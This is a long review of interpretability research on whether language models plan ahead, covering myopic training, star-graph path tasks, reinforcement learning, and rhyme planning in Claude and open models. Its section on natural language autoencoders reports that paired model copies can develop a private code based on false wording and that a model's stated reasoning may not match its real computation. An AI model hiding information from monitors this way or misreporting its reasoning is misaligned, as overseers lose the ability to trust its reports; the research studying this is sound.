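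A later experiment is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that preparation grows with model size. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained four-layer models, much smaller than GPT-2, on simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap six times as large as GPT-2's. The training runs lasted only 1,000 steps, which may account for part of the difference.

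### Preparation without a planned word

Rofin and colleagues also identified what myopic models fail to learn. One of their toy tasks starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three that includes "A", and the model must then write the token that most often followed "A". The natural solution needs two attention steps. A head in the first layer marks each position where the previous token was "A", and a head in the second layer collects the tokens at those positions. The marks don't help predict the next random token, so the model can learn to make them only from the loss on later tokens. Ordinary models got the first answer token right 99% of the time and myopic models 76%.

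When the model stores the fact that the previous token was "A", it is pre-caching information about the past in a form that will be convenient later, not planning a word. Transformers do a lot of this, and the myopia gap measures all pre-caching together, so a large gap isn't a measure of planning. In the children's stories, probes could recover grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, about equally well from myopic and ordinary models. The only property that depended much on later losses was how far into the original story the excerpt came from.

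Planning can also occur without pre-caching. In the accountant sentence, a representation of "accountant" at "is" helps the model choose "an", so the model can learn it from the loss at "is" alone. Under Wu and colleagues' definitions, this counts as breadcrumbs, because the feature helps predict the next token. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Wu and colleagues studied representations that don't help with the next token, whereas backward planning relies on ones that do. The Austin representation at "Texas", which probably affects only the later word, would be a better candidate for pre-caching. Evidence for breadcrumbs is therefore evidence against deliberate storage for later, but it doesn't settle whether a model uses a later word to choose the next token.

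Rofin and colleagues add a third source of information about the future, which they call circuit sharing. Because the model uses the same weights at every position, a feature that training develops for one position also tends to appear at others, where it may be useless. They demonstrated this in a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the contents of squares that made no difference to the legal next moves. When Rofin and colleagues traced the training signal for these squares, the part that came from predicting the next move was indistinguishable from zero. The part from predicting later moves was positive, and the part from circuit sharing was probably larger. These estimates were noisy and came from a single training run. Myopic training doesn't remove circuit sharing, so even a myopic model's hidden states can contain information that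 its next prediction doesn't need.

### Which features matter later in Gemma 2

Tracing the training signal means training a model twice, which is too expensive for a large one. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues used a substitute that needs only the finished model. A sparse autoencoder, which does for a hidden state what a transcoder does for an MLP, gave them 16,384 features at layer 15. They ablated each one at a token where it was strongly active and measured how much Gemma's predictions changed over the tokens that followed, within a window of ten. Their measure is

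Q = (sum of changes in the predictions of later tokens) / (change in the prediction of the next token),

where a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the feature. A feature with a high Q matters mostly later, and one with a low Q matters mostly at once.

The 14,565 scores left after dropping features with little effect anywhere varied widely. A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, and one for class and method definitions in computer code scored more than 13,000. Features for poverty (0.66) and public gatherings (0.23) were more typical. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes, which fits the idea that formal languages often require a model to store information, such as the need for a closing bracket, and use it much later.

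Rofin and colleagues then tested whether high-Q features make later tokens readable. As in *Future Lens*, they trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead, then compared the directions each map relies on most with the direction of every feature. If pre-caching explained look-ahead, features with a high Q should lie closest to those directions. Instead, the correlation between Q and closeness was negative at every distance ahead, meaning that features that serve the next token contributed more to reading later tokens than features that matter mainly later. They call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

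The result is good evidence about average text. As the readings from GPT-J suggested, much of what a linear map can predict a few tokens ahead is word endings, punctuation and fixed phrases, where the features that predict the next token would also help predict the following ones. The result is weaker evidence about planned words. An "accountant" feature at "is" would change the article and then the noun, so its Q would probably be unremarkable, and the method would not identify it as pre-cached even if it were a plan. Rofin and colleagues measured Q on fixed texts, where the real article is already in place when the model predicts the noun. Their maps also show only what can be read from the model's activations, not what causes a particular later word.

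Q approximates the balance of training signals only near the finished model, and the derivation assumes that the model predicts its data perfectly. Rofin and colleagues studied one layer of one fairly small model. They did not test whether ablating a feature changed a specific later word in Gemma's output, which is the kind of test that supports the claims about rhymes.

### Does continuing from real text weaken the pressure to plan?

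All of these experiments on text use teacher forcing, in which the model always continues from the real text and never from its own output. Critics of next-token prediction often point to errors that accumulate when a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer contains at least one error more than 85% of the time. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) consider this accumulation a problem of carrying out a plan, but argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan in the first place.

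Their example is a graph shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the centre and the end of one arm, and the model must write the path between them. If the arms are 4–9–1–3, 4–8–2–7 and 4–5–10–6, the path from 4 to 7 is 4, 8, 2, 7. To choose 8, the model must trace the path back from 7. The later steps need no planning, because in training the model is given the correct 8 and only has to find the connection that starts with it.

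Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. They expect a model to learn it quickly. The losses at 2 and 7 then fall almost to zero. The off-diagonal terms in the gradient table still exist, but they provide almost no correction because the later predictions are already right. Only the loss at 8 remains, and it is of little help in learning to trace back from 7. Tracing back takes several steps, and if any one of them is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so getting only some steps right doesn't reduce the loss. With C candidate operations at each of l steps, training would have to search through Cˡ combinations.

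The results matched this account. After training on 200,000 graphs, the models fitted the training examples perfectly but found the right path on new graphs only about as often as if they had picked an arm at random. This held for small transformers, for a pretrained GPT-2 and for Mamba, a different kind of network. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node instead of the correct one, nearly all the models followed that node's arm to its end, even if it was the wrong arm. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) notes that a model generating text on its own builds the rest of its answer on a mistaken first choice.

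Two changes to the training helped. One was to have the model write the path backwards, from 7 to 4. It then never faced a difficult choice, and even small models learned the task. The other was "teacherless" training, in which Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the revealed part of the answer with meaningless placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt, much as in the multi-token training discussed later. In most settings the models couldn't even fit the training data this way. On some of the easier graphs it worked, and a pretrained GPT-2 learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

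However, the star graph doesn't settle whether teacher forcing is to blame. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure, but found that models also failed when trained to predict only the first node, with no easy tokens to cheat on. This is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that the cheat does harm by removing the guidance the rest of the path could have given, but it doesn't explain why the goal alone isn't enough to learn from. Frydenlund suspected the shuffled list of connections. When each arm's connections were kept together and the question came before the graph, all the models learned the task with ordinary teacher forcing, for up to five arms. When the question came after the graph instead, every run succeeded for two arms but only 9% did for four or five. When the connections were shuffled, the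 models failed in either order. So part of the difficulty lies in how a left-to-right model represents the graph.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same thing happens in stories. An author chooses a backstory so that it will resolve the conflict, but a model that has read the conflict and the backstory can predict the resolution without learning how the author prepared it. They admit that this conjecture is hard to test. The accountant sentence shows why the argument may not extend to all language. The model must predict "an" before it sees the noun, but it can do so with a single inference from "financial records" to "accountant", which the loss at "is" rewards directly. The argument applies best where the early choice depends on a long chain of hidden steps.

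### Would reinforcement learning strengthen it?

Teacher forcing also never makes a model continue from its own tokens. If the model gives "a" a higher probability than "an" where the text has "an", training penalizes it at that position, but the model then continues from the correct "an" and never has to find a noun that fits "a". In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer and training rewards it according to the result, so an early token that leaves no good continuation can make it lose the reward. This is a plausible reason to expect more preparation from reinforcement learning. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, describe early models trained on next tokens as limited to "short-horizon, reactive responses" and credit reinforcement learning with the advance in planning that came with OpenAI's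 o1 models.

Their analysis, also of finding paths in graphs, suggests a more modest role for reinforcement learning. They first show that a model trained on example paths learns to predict each next node with a probability equal to its share among training examples with the same current node and goal. If no examples have that combination, the model's output can be anything. They then consider policy gradient, a basic form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the loss on each answer by that answer's reward. If a correct path earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the loss is identical to that of ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct paths.

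The gain therefore comes from exploration. As the model improves, it finds correct paths that were missing from the original examples and learns from them. In this simple form, reinforcement learning changes only the texts the model trains on. The off-diagonal terms stay the same, so there is no new kind of correction between positions. Any effect on planning would have to come from the different texts, for example because they no longer include endings that the model could not have prepared.

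Wang and colleagues did not test for hidden preparation, and their set-up rules it out. They used a one-layer transformer, in which attention can read earlier tokens but not results computed at earlier positions. Pre-caching needs at least two layers, as in the sine task. Their proofs also assume that each prediction depends only on the goal and the current node. They use "planning" to mean the ability to write a valid path, whether or not the model represents the path's later nodes in advance.

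A more direct test would measure planning in the same multi-layer model before and after reinforcement learning, but one of their findings suggests a complication. Without a penalty for drifting away from the original model, policy gradient made the outputs steadily less varied, even after the model had reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs. When a model writes fewer different answers, its later words are easier to predict from any hidden state. If later words became easier to predict after reinforcement learning, the narrower range of answers could be the cause, and only an intervention on the hidden states could show that the model had begun to prepare more.

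## Did Claude choose its rhyme before writing the line?

Rhyme is a useful test of planning because it constrains the last word of a line, and a poet who ignores it until then may find that no rhyming word fits. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhymes. They gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku, always choosing its most probable token, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

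Haiku could have improvised, waiting until the end of the line to look for a word that rhymed and made sense. Or it could have represented candidate rhymes before the line began and written towards one of them. The researchers expected improvisation and, according to Anthropic, had set out to show that the model didn't plan, so they were at least not looking for the result they got.

### A graph of features

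To find out what led to "rabbit", they had to follow the computation inside Haiku. Single neurons are poor units for this because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The method comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the hidden state x at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer l:

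feature activations: a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · x(l))

estimated MLP output: ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) · a(1) + … + W_dec(l→l) · a(l)

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec by rewarding estimates close to the real MLP outputs and penalising the use of many features at once. JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into zero. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at an average token. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it most, so a feature that responds to "rabbit" in many texts gets the label "rabbit".

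Putting these features in place of Haiku's MLPs gives the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues then adjust it to each prompt. They hold the attention weights at the values Haiku gave them, and they add an error term wherever ŷ differs from the real MLP output. The adjusted model then gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms:

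contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight of the paths from s to t.

An attribution graph has a point for each active feature and an arrow for each contribution. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes about 90% of the points, which loses roughly 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers group the remaining features by hand, for example all those related to one rhyme.

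The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues use it only to generate hypotheses, which they test in Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so the results could not influence the labels.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found that an important part of it ran through the line break, a separate token between the two lines. They had expected features for rhyme and features for meaning to meet at the end of the line instead. Features active at "it" drove features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et", and these drove features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features contributed to features at the last position before the rhyme that promote writing "rabbit". The full graph also had features for words containing the "ab" sound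 in "grab", so Haiku was matching more than the final syllable.

Haiku often seems to store information at line breaks. In several of their other cases, Lindsey and colleagues found important features on line breaks, full stops and similar tokens. The first word of the new line, "His", could begin a line with almost any ending, so the "rabbit" features probably do little to help predict it, which would make them a candidate for pre-caching.

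Lindsey and colleagues also made a graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break contributed to features that are active before phrases such as "like a", which suggests that Haiku set up a comparison because it could end in "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku replaced this transition with one that suited "habit". This is backward planning in both senses introduced earlier, because the representation of the later word changed an earlier word, and the new word suited the new ending. Their study contains one other case of working backward, in which a model started from a hinted answer to a mathematics problem.

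### Changing the rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, a stronger change than ablating it. They inject a feature by activating it where it was inactive. In their first tests on the couplet, they intervened at the line break and measured the probability of the last word. Suppressing the features for the planned words or the rhyme sound, or injecting others, strongly affected that probability.

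They then varied where they intervened, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" at one token at a time. The "green" feature came from a different poem and responds to the word in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. If injecting "green" simply made Haiku more likely to write that word, it should have worked at least as well closer to the end of the line.

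The position test is harder to interpret because Ameisen and colleagues keep attention weights fixed during interventions of this kind. If the heads at the end of the line were already attending to the line break, a "green" placed elsewhere might have been unable to affect the last word, even if Haiku could have used it with its attention free to change. The test is still good evidence that the last word drew on the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) calls the test the sharpest part of the evidence for planning, but did not find a planning site at the line break in much smaller open models.

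In the next test, Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku regenerate the whole second line after each intervention, and estimated the probability of each last word from 500 samples. With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". With "green" injected, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme. In both cases the structure of the line changed to suit its ending.

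Lindsey and colleagues argue that Haiku considers several alternatives instead of merely predicting its own output. The strongest of the four claims requires evidence like the change to "habit", which was already active at the line break. But few words rhyme with "grab it", so with "rabbit" gone, Haiku might have arrived at "habit" from the rhyme alone, whether or not the two words had been competing. Even if they had, Haiku may have chosen the word with the stronger feature without comparing the lines that each would require.

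To test more than one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into each of 25 randomly sampled poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, or 35 of 50 lines if they tried each word once per poem. Some lines lead up to the new word. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", injecting "rabbit" produced a line about stories that make "pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". Other lines barely prepare for it, as when injecting "green" into a poem about a bot named Claude produced "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the "rabbit" examples ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal's meaning as well as the word.

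The 70% figure counts only last words, so it measures how well an injected word controls the ending, not how well the rest of the line leads up to it. It also doesn't measure how often Haiku plans on its own. Haiku probably does so at least sometimes, because it must have some mechanism for using a word that researchers place at the line break, and training would be unlikely to produce that mechanism if the model never put words there itself.

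### How general is the result?

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan. The first explanation is plausible because transcoder features are often narrower than the concept researchers want to find. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A planned word could therefore be spread over features that nobody recognises as belonging to it, so Haiku may plan in more than half of the poems.

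Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call existence proofs, and they say the sample is undoubtedly biased by the limits of their tools.

Even in a successful case, the graph leaves out much of the computation. The transcoder's average normalised reconstruction error on Haiku was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often an uncorrected replacement model predicted the same next token as the original, but only for a smaller, 18-layer model. The two agreed on 50% of the test prompts, a set that left out cases where the original's prediction was wrong or highly confident. For Haiku, error terms correct the replacement model on each prompt to match the original, but these terms have no interpretation.

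The poem graph also shows the information that moves from the line break to the end of the line, but not why the attention heads at the end attend to the line break. If Haiku finds the planned word by recognising that it has reached the place for a rhyme, the graph would omit that step.

The replacement model might also reach the right output by a different route from Haiku's. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer. Interventions on Haiku itself avoid most of this problem, but the researchers typically try an intervention at a range of layers and use the version with the largest effect, so the effects they report are close to the strongest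 their method can produce.

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers can't rerun the interventions or look for poems in which they fail, and the evidence comes from the company that makes the model. Maar and colleagues call the study qualitative and developed simpler tests that work on open models. One well-tested couplet is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme, so the small number of examples matters mainly for broader claims. Anthropic's public summary states that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", which is much broader than a result about rhymes in one model, with visible plans in half the poems.

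### Translating a hidden state into English

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues studied the same couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Anthropic model. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study and needs no list of features. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of one token's vector and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the original hidden state from this explanation alone.

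Training tries to make the estimate as close as possible to the original. For a hidden state h and an explanation z, it minimises the average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖², the squared distance between the two. The researchers report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the states from their mean),

which is 0 if the reconstructor always answers with the average state, and 1 if it is perfect. The versions in their study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

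An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model has never received a hidden state as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce such summaries from hidden states and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Next, they used reinforcement learning, giving the verbalizer a higher reward the better the reconstructor recovered the state from its explanation. This reward does not require explanations to be true or readable. The training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text helped to keep them readable.

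Given Opus 4.6's state at the line break after "grab it", the verbalizer wrote several short paragraphs about a humorous verse, nearly all of which included "rabbit". It suggested endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit" and also mentioned "habit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this suggests a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit". A caption in Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is more definite and presents the explanations as showing that Opus 4.6 plans its rhyme ahead of time.

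### How an explanation can be wrong

The same explanation also quoted a line, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions are common and don't become rarer with training. When they used another model to check the verbalizer's claims about ordinary texts, claims about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for repeated themes in explanations, and "rabbit" is certainly one here. But they measured accuracy only on claims about text the model had already read, so their results aren't evidence that claims about what it intends to write are accurate.

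The verbalizer may also add its own inferences. It is a copy of a capable language model, and it was first trained on summaries that describe what is likely to come next. If the state at the line break encoded only that the text is a couplet, that it mentions a carrot and that the rhyme is with "grab it", the verbalizer could still infer "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle infer more than a state contains.

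A good reconstruction doesn't settle the question, because an explanation can help the reconstructor without being accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to identify a hidden state. They compare these explanations with a model's written reasoning, which may not describe the process that produced its answer. For example, Haiku's account of how it adds two numbers doesn't match the features that do the adding. An explanation that repeatedly mentions rabbits could identify the right state simply because few other texts combine carrots with a rhyme on "grab it".

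Chalnev independently developed a similar method and found that its explanations identified the correct hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip from hidden state to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes were better than the explanations at classifying the same states.

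The two copies could also develop a private code, in which a false statement reliably gives the reconstructor information about the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it probably didn't depend on unusual wording. But these changes preserve false claims, so the test could miss a code that relies on them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that in an artificial setting, where the researchers knew exactly what each state contained, verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently came to rely on false wording. This makes the paraphrase test less reassuring, though it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in Opus 4.6.

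### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test the reading with an intervention. They edited the explanation at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited explanation into hidden states, and they took the difference Δ between the two. They then added this direction to the real state h at the line break, in the layer on which they had trained the verbalizer:

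new state = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖.

α sets the length of the added vector relative to the state. Once α reached 0.5, Opus 4.6 no longer ended the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The researchers estimate that the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". The added vector was also large, at half the length of the state. Because the edited text mentioned mice repeatedly, the vector might have promoted any sentence containing "mouse", whether or not Opus 4.6 had a plan at the line break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this and point to another experiment, in which the system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user asked for an odd one. When they changed only "reward" to "penalty"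 in the explanations, Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often. That result supports the method in general, but not the claim about the rhyme. Steering at each of the other tokens in turn, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "green", would test that claim more directly.

Opus 4.6 may also have recalled the rhyme instead of composing it. Without any intervention, it completed the couplet with exactly the line that Haiku had written, which Anthropic published in March 2025 and which may have been in Opus 4.6's training data. A recalled "rabbit" could still be present at the line break and influence the words leading up to it, but it would not be evidence that the model had chosen the word from several candidates. Testing new couplets would avoid this problem.

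Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a more precise intervention. They replaced the whole state at the line break with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation, scaled to the original length, instead of adding a direction. In Haiku, with a verbalizer trained on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, this consistently produced "mouse". In Opus 4.6 it changed nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most in a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The Haiku experiment supports the original finding with a second method, but the evidence that Opus 4.6 holds its rhyme at the line break comes only from the steering result.

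## Do open models plan rhymes, and where is the plan held?

In four papers from 2026, researchers looked for rhyme planning in open models, whose hidden states anyone can read and change, unlike Claude's. They found that changing one hidden state at the end of the first line is often enough to change the rhyme at the end of the second line. The researchers disagree about whether this shows a plan, and two of the papers reach opposite conclusions about some of the same models.

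A rhyming couplet alone doesn't show that a model planned the rhyme. Maar and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 9B the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and it continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Gemma could have selected "trick" before it wrote "And", then written "enduring every" to lead up to it, which is the kind of planning Lindsey and colleagues reported in Haiku. But it could also have written "And stood for years, enduring" as it would in any sentence about an old house, and selected a rhyming word only near the end of the line, after its attention heads retrieved the sound of "brick" from the first line.

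Some of Gemma's other attempts at this couplet suggest that it looked back for a rhyme at the end of the line instead of planning one. One ends in "a testament to stick" and another in "a steadfast trick", neither of which makes much sense. A model that had started from the rhyme should have been able to do better, although Gemma might also have chosen "trick" early and led up to it badly. We can't tell from the text alone which explanation is right.

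### Changing the rhyme at the last word of the first line

Maar and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 23 models from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For every size except the largest Qwen3, they tested both a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

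Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, sets of words that all rhyme with each other, such as "king" and "ring". The researchers computed steering vectors from 85 of each family's lines and kept the other 20 for testing. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, or 1,000 couplets per family. The researchers then repeated this while adding a steering vector towards another family at a single token.

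Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In nearly all of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Only the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering, fell well short. These are best-case figures, because each comes from the layer and position where steering had the largest effect on that model.

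Hanna and Ameisen made a similar change with transcoder features in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and set the rhyme features from another couplet to seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. This is weaker than the steering results, but the 14B model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without any intervention. The method also probably missed part of the rhyme, because Qwen3 represents a sound such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and their rule for finding these features caught only some of them.

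In prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at "fright" with the hidden state at "fear" from an otherwise identical prompt. In one case, the patched model completed the couplet with "someone would appear". As controls, they substituted a vector of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and neither produced the new rhyme more than occasionally.

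None of these results distinguishes planning from looking back. In an early layer, the hidden state at "brick" mostly represents "brick", so steering it towards "-ain" comes close to replacing the word with one that rhymes with "rain". A model that only looks back for the sound would then find the new sound and write "rain" without any planning. The layers where the interventions work fit this explanation. Last-word steering typically worked in the lower layers, and Ma and Rui could redirect a rhyme from "dark" to "night" by patching the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the line. Their definition still counts such a position as a planning site, because it only requires that the rhyme change.

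Maar and colleagues ruled out a simpler version of this objection, that their vector might only have swapped one token for another because all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token. Between 51% and 72% of the rhyming words, depending on the model family, were single tokens, and the results barely changed when the researchers kept only first lines that ended in such a word. The vector therefore changes something about sound, but this could still be the sound of the word the model has just read.

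### The line break as a planning site

The line break is a better place to look for a plan because the token has no sound. Any information about rhyme there must have come from earlier positions, and it might include a word the model has selected. Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's "rabbit" features at this position.

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of their model sizes, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It worked in the middle layers of both the base and instruction-tuned versions, and was slightly less effective than steering at the last word.

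Ma and Rui tested 14 models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B, and compared what a probe can read at the line break with what the model uses there. For the probes, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They then trained linear probes to predict the last word of the new line from hidden states at different positions. In the largest models, probes at the line break were much more accurate than probes at tokens within the second line, although those tokens are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma 3, the largest gap in accuracy between the line break and the first token of the second line grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to eight billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

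The patching results were very different. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts and drew 20 completions from each. When they replaced the hidden states at all layers of one position, the completion took the other prompt's rhyme this often:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
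| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break. In tests that patched one layer at a time, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of completions took the new rhyme (confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff from one position to the other. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word worked throughout the layers and patching the line break never did, so later tokens in these models seem to read the rhyme directly from the last word.

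The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors, ten rhyme families and many more prompts. Steering at the line break changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma 3 27B, but had no detectable effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Maar and colleagues had independently found the same site in Gemma 3 27B, so the Gemma result is one of the best supported about rhyme in open models.

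The probes found rhyme information at the line break in models that didn't use it there. Ma and Rui acknowledge that attention may have copied the sound from the previous word. The probe results alone would have led them to conclude that Llama 3.1 70B holds its rhyme plan at the line break, which it doesn't appear to do.

### Five heads that copy the rhyme

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word of the first line. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 attend almost exclusively to that word. Replacing the outputs of these three together had almost no effect, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions.

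A stricter test isolated the route from the last word, through the heads, to the line break. The researchers first ran the original prompt with only the state at the last word replaced, and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then reran the original prompt, changing only those outputs to the saved ones. This gave the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Sets of five randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90% figure is uncertain, again because there were so few prompts, and its interval extends past 100%.

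The five heads attend to the rhyme word, so they copy at least its sound to the line break. The experiment doesn't show that they also copy a word already chosen to end the next line. A model that doesn't plan its rhyme, and instead looks back for the sound when it needs it, could also benefit from this copying if it made the sound easier to find.

Gemma 3 27B does not depend on the copy either. Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to the last word, the line break, or both, and measured how well it rhymed. With both blocked, the model failed to rhyme. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and wrote lines that led up to the rhyme, although the lines did so best when both were available. Changing the state at the line break is enough to redirect the rhyme, but the model can rhyme without that state.

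The same test gave 67% in Gemma 3 27B and almost nothing in the others, so the difference comes from the models, but the reason is unclear. Size doesn't explain it, since Gemma 2 9B has the site and Llama 3.1 70B lacks it. Instruction tuning doesn't either, since the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also have it. Gemma reads the comma and the line break as separate tokens while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and show no effect.

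### A corrected claim about two small models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The method was close to the original because cross-layer transcoders are publicly available for both models. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given only one line, but rhymed 78% of the time after an example couplet. The prompts therefore consisted of a complete couplet, a third line and most of a fourth. One prompt ended "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage".

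Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected the feature for "around" at one token at a time. Injecting it at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" to 0.457, while at every other position the probability stayed near 0.00000005. The last position was the most effective in 95 of 136 combinations of prompt and injected word, and in 164 of 264 with a transcoder that had more features. The strongest injections into Llama 3.2 1B also produced a spike at the last position.

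The intervention worked at only one token in the small models, as it did in the position test with "green" in Haiku. In Haiku, that token was the line break, many words before the rhyme. In the small models, it comes immediately before the rhyme, so the intervention changes the very next token. Hanna and Ameisen don't count effects on the next token as forward planning, and a feature that promotes "around" should work best where the model is about to write the last word.

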